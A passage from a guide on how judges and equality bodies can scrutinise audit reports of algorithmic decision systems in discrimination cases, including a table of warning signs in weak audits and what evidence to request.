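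An individual can also complain to the Défenseur des droits, which can demand explanations and documents that the individual would struggle to obtain. If none of these routes works, it may still be possible to test the algorithm from outside. Global Witness, for example, bought advertisements on Facebook and learned who saw them.

### How a judge or equality body should read an audit report

A claimant's figures and a respondent's audit have to meet different standards. The surname analysis had obvious gaps, but it was enough to require the employer to answer. A respondent's audit has to provide that answer, so after reading it, a judge should ask whether discrimination is still a plausible explanation.

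The judge can first check that the audit covers the system that made the disputed decisions. Results for the benefits agency's 2025 model do not show how its 2018 model treated people, and vice versa. The same problem arises when a firm tests only the model's output but its staff override some decisions, or when a supplier tests the software on another client's customers.

Next, the judge should identify the rule or practice that the claimant is challenging and look for the selection rates for everyone it affected. If the report starts with people in the same risk grade, the judge should ask who set the grades and request the overall figures.

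Measures of accuracy need similar care, because an agency that checks mostly high-scoring households will find most of its overpayments among them, even if overpayments are just as common among other households. An auditor who measures accuracy only on the checked files will miss this, so the judge should ask whether a random sample confirms the result.

Several features of a report should prompt further questions:

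| Sign of a weak report | What it may hide | What to request |
|---|---|---|
| One result for all jobs or products | Disparities in opposite directions that cancel out | Results for each job or product |
| Ratios or percentages without counts | A group too small to support a conclusion | The number of people behind each rate |
| "No significant disparity" in a small group | A large gap that the test could not detect | The smallest gap the test could have found |
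| A pass mark of 0.8 with no legal reason | A high relative risk of refusal | Refusal rates and the reason for the threshold |
| A single measure, with no date for its choice | Other measures that gave worse results | The test plan and all results |
| Success figures for the whole organisation | A model that contributes little | Results with and without the model |
| No other models or rules considered | A less harmful way to achieve the same aim | Records of the alternatives and their costs |
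| A conclusion that the system "does not discriminate" | Assumptions about comparability or justification | The facts behind each legal assumption |

The judge should also ask who paid for the audit, who chose the data and whether another expert could repeat the calculations. An internal audit can be more reliable than an independent one if the firm let the independent auditor see only selected results. If the firm has deleted the personal data, the expert can still check the arithmetic from the saved code and counts.

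A weak audit report does not itself prove discrimination, and a claimant who shows no facts suggesting discrimination will still lose. Once the claimant has shown such facts, the burden of proof shifts to the respondent, and gaps in the audit count against the respondent. A judge who cannot tell whether a model was necessary should therefore find that the respondent has not justified it.
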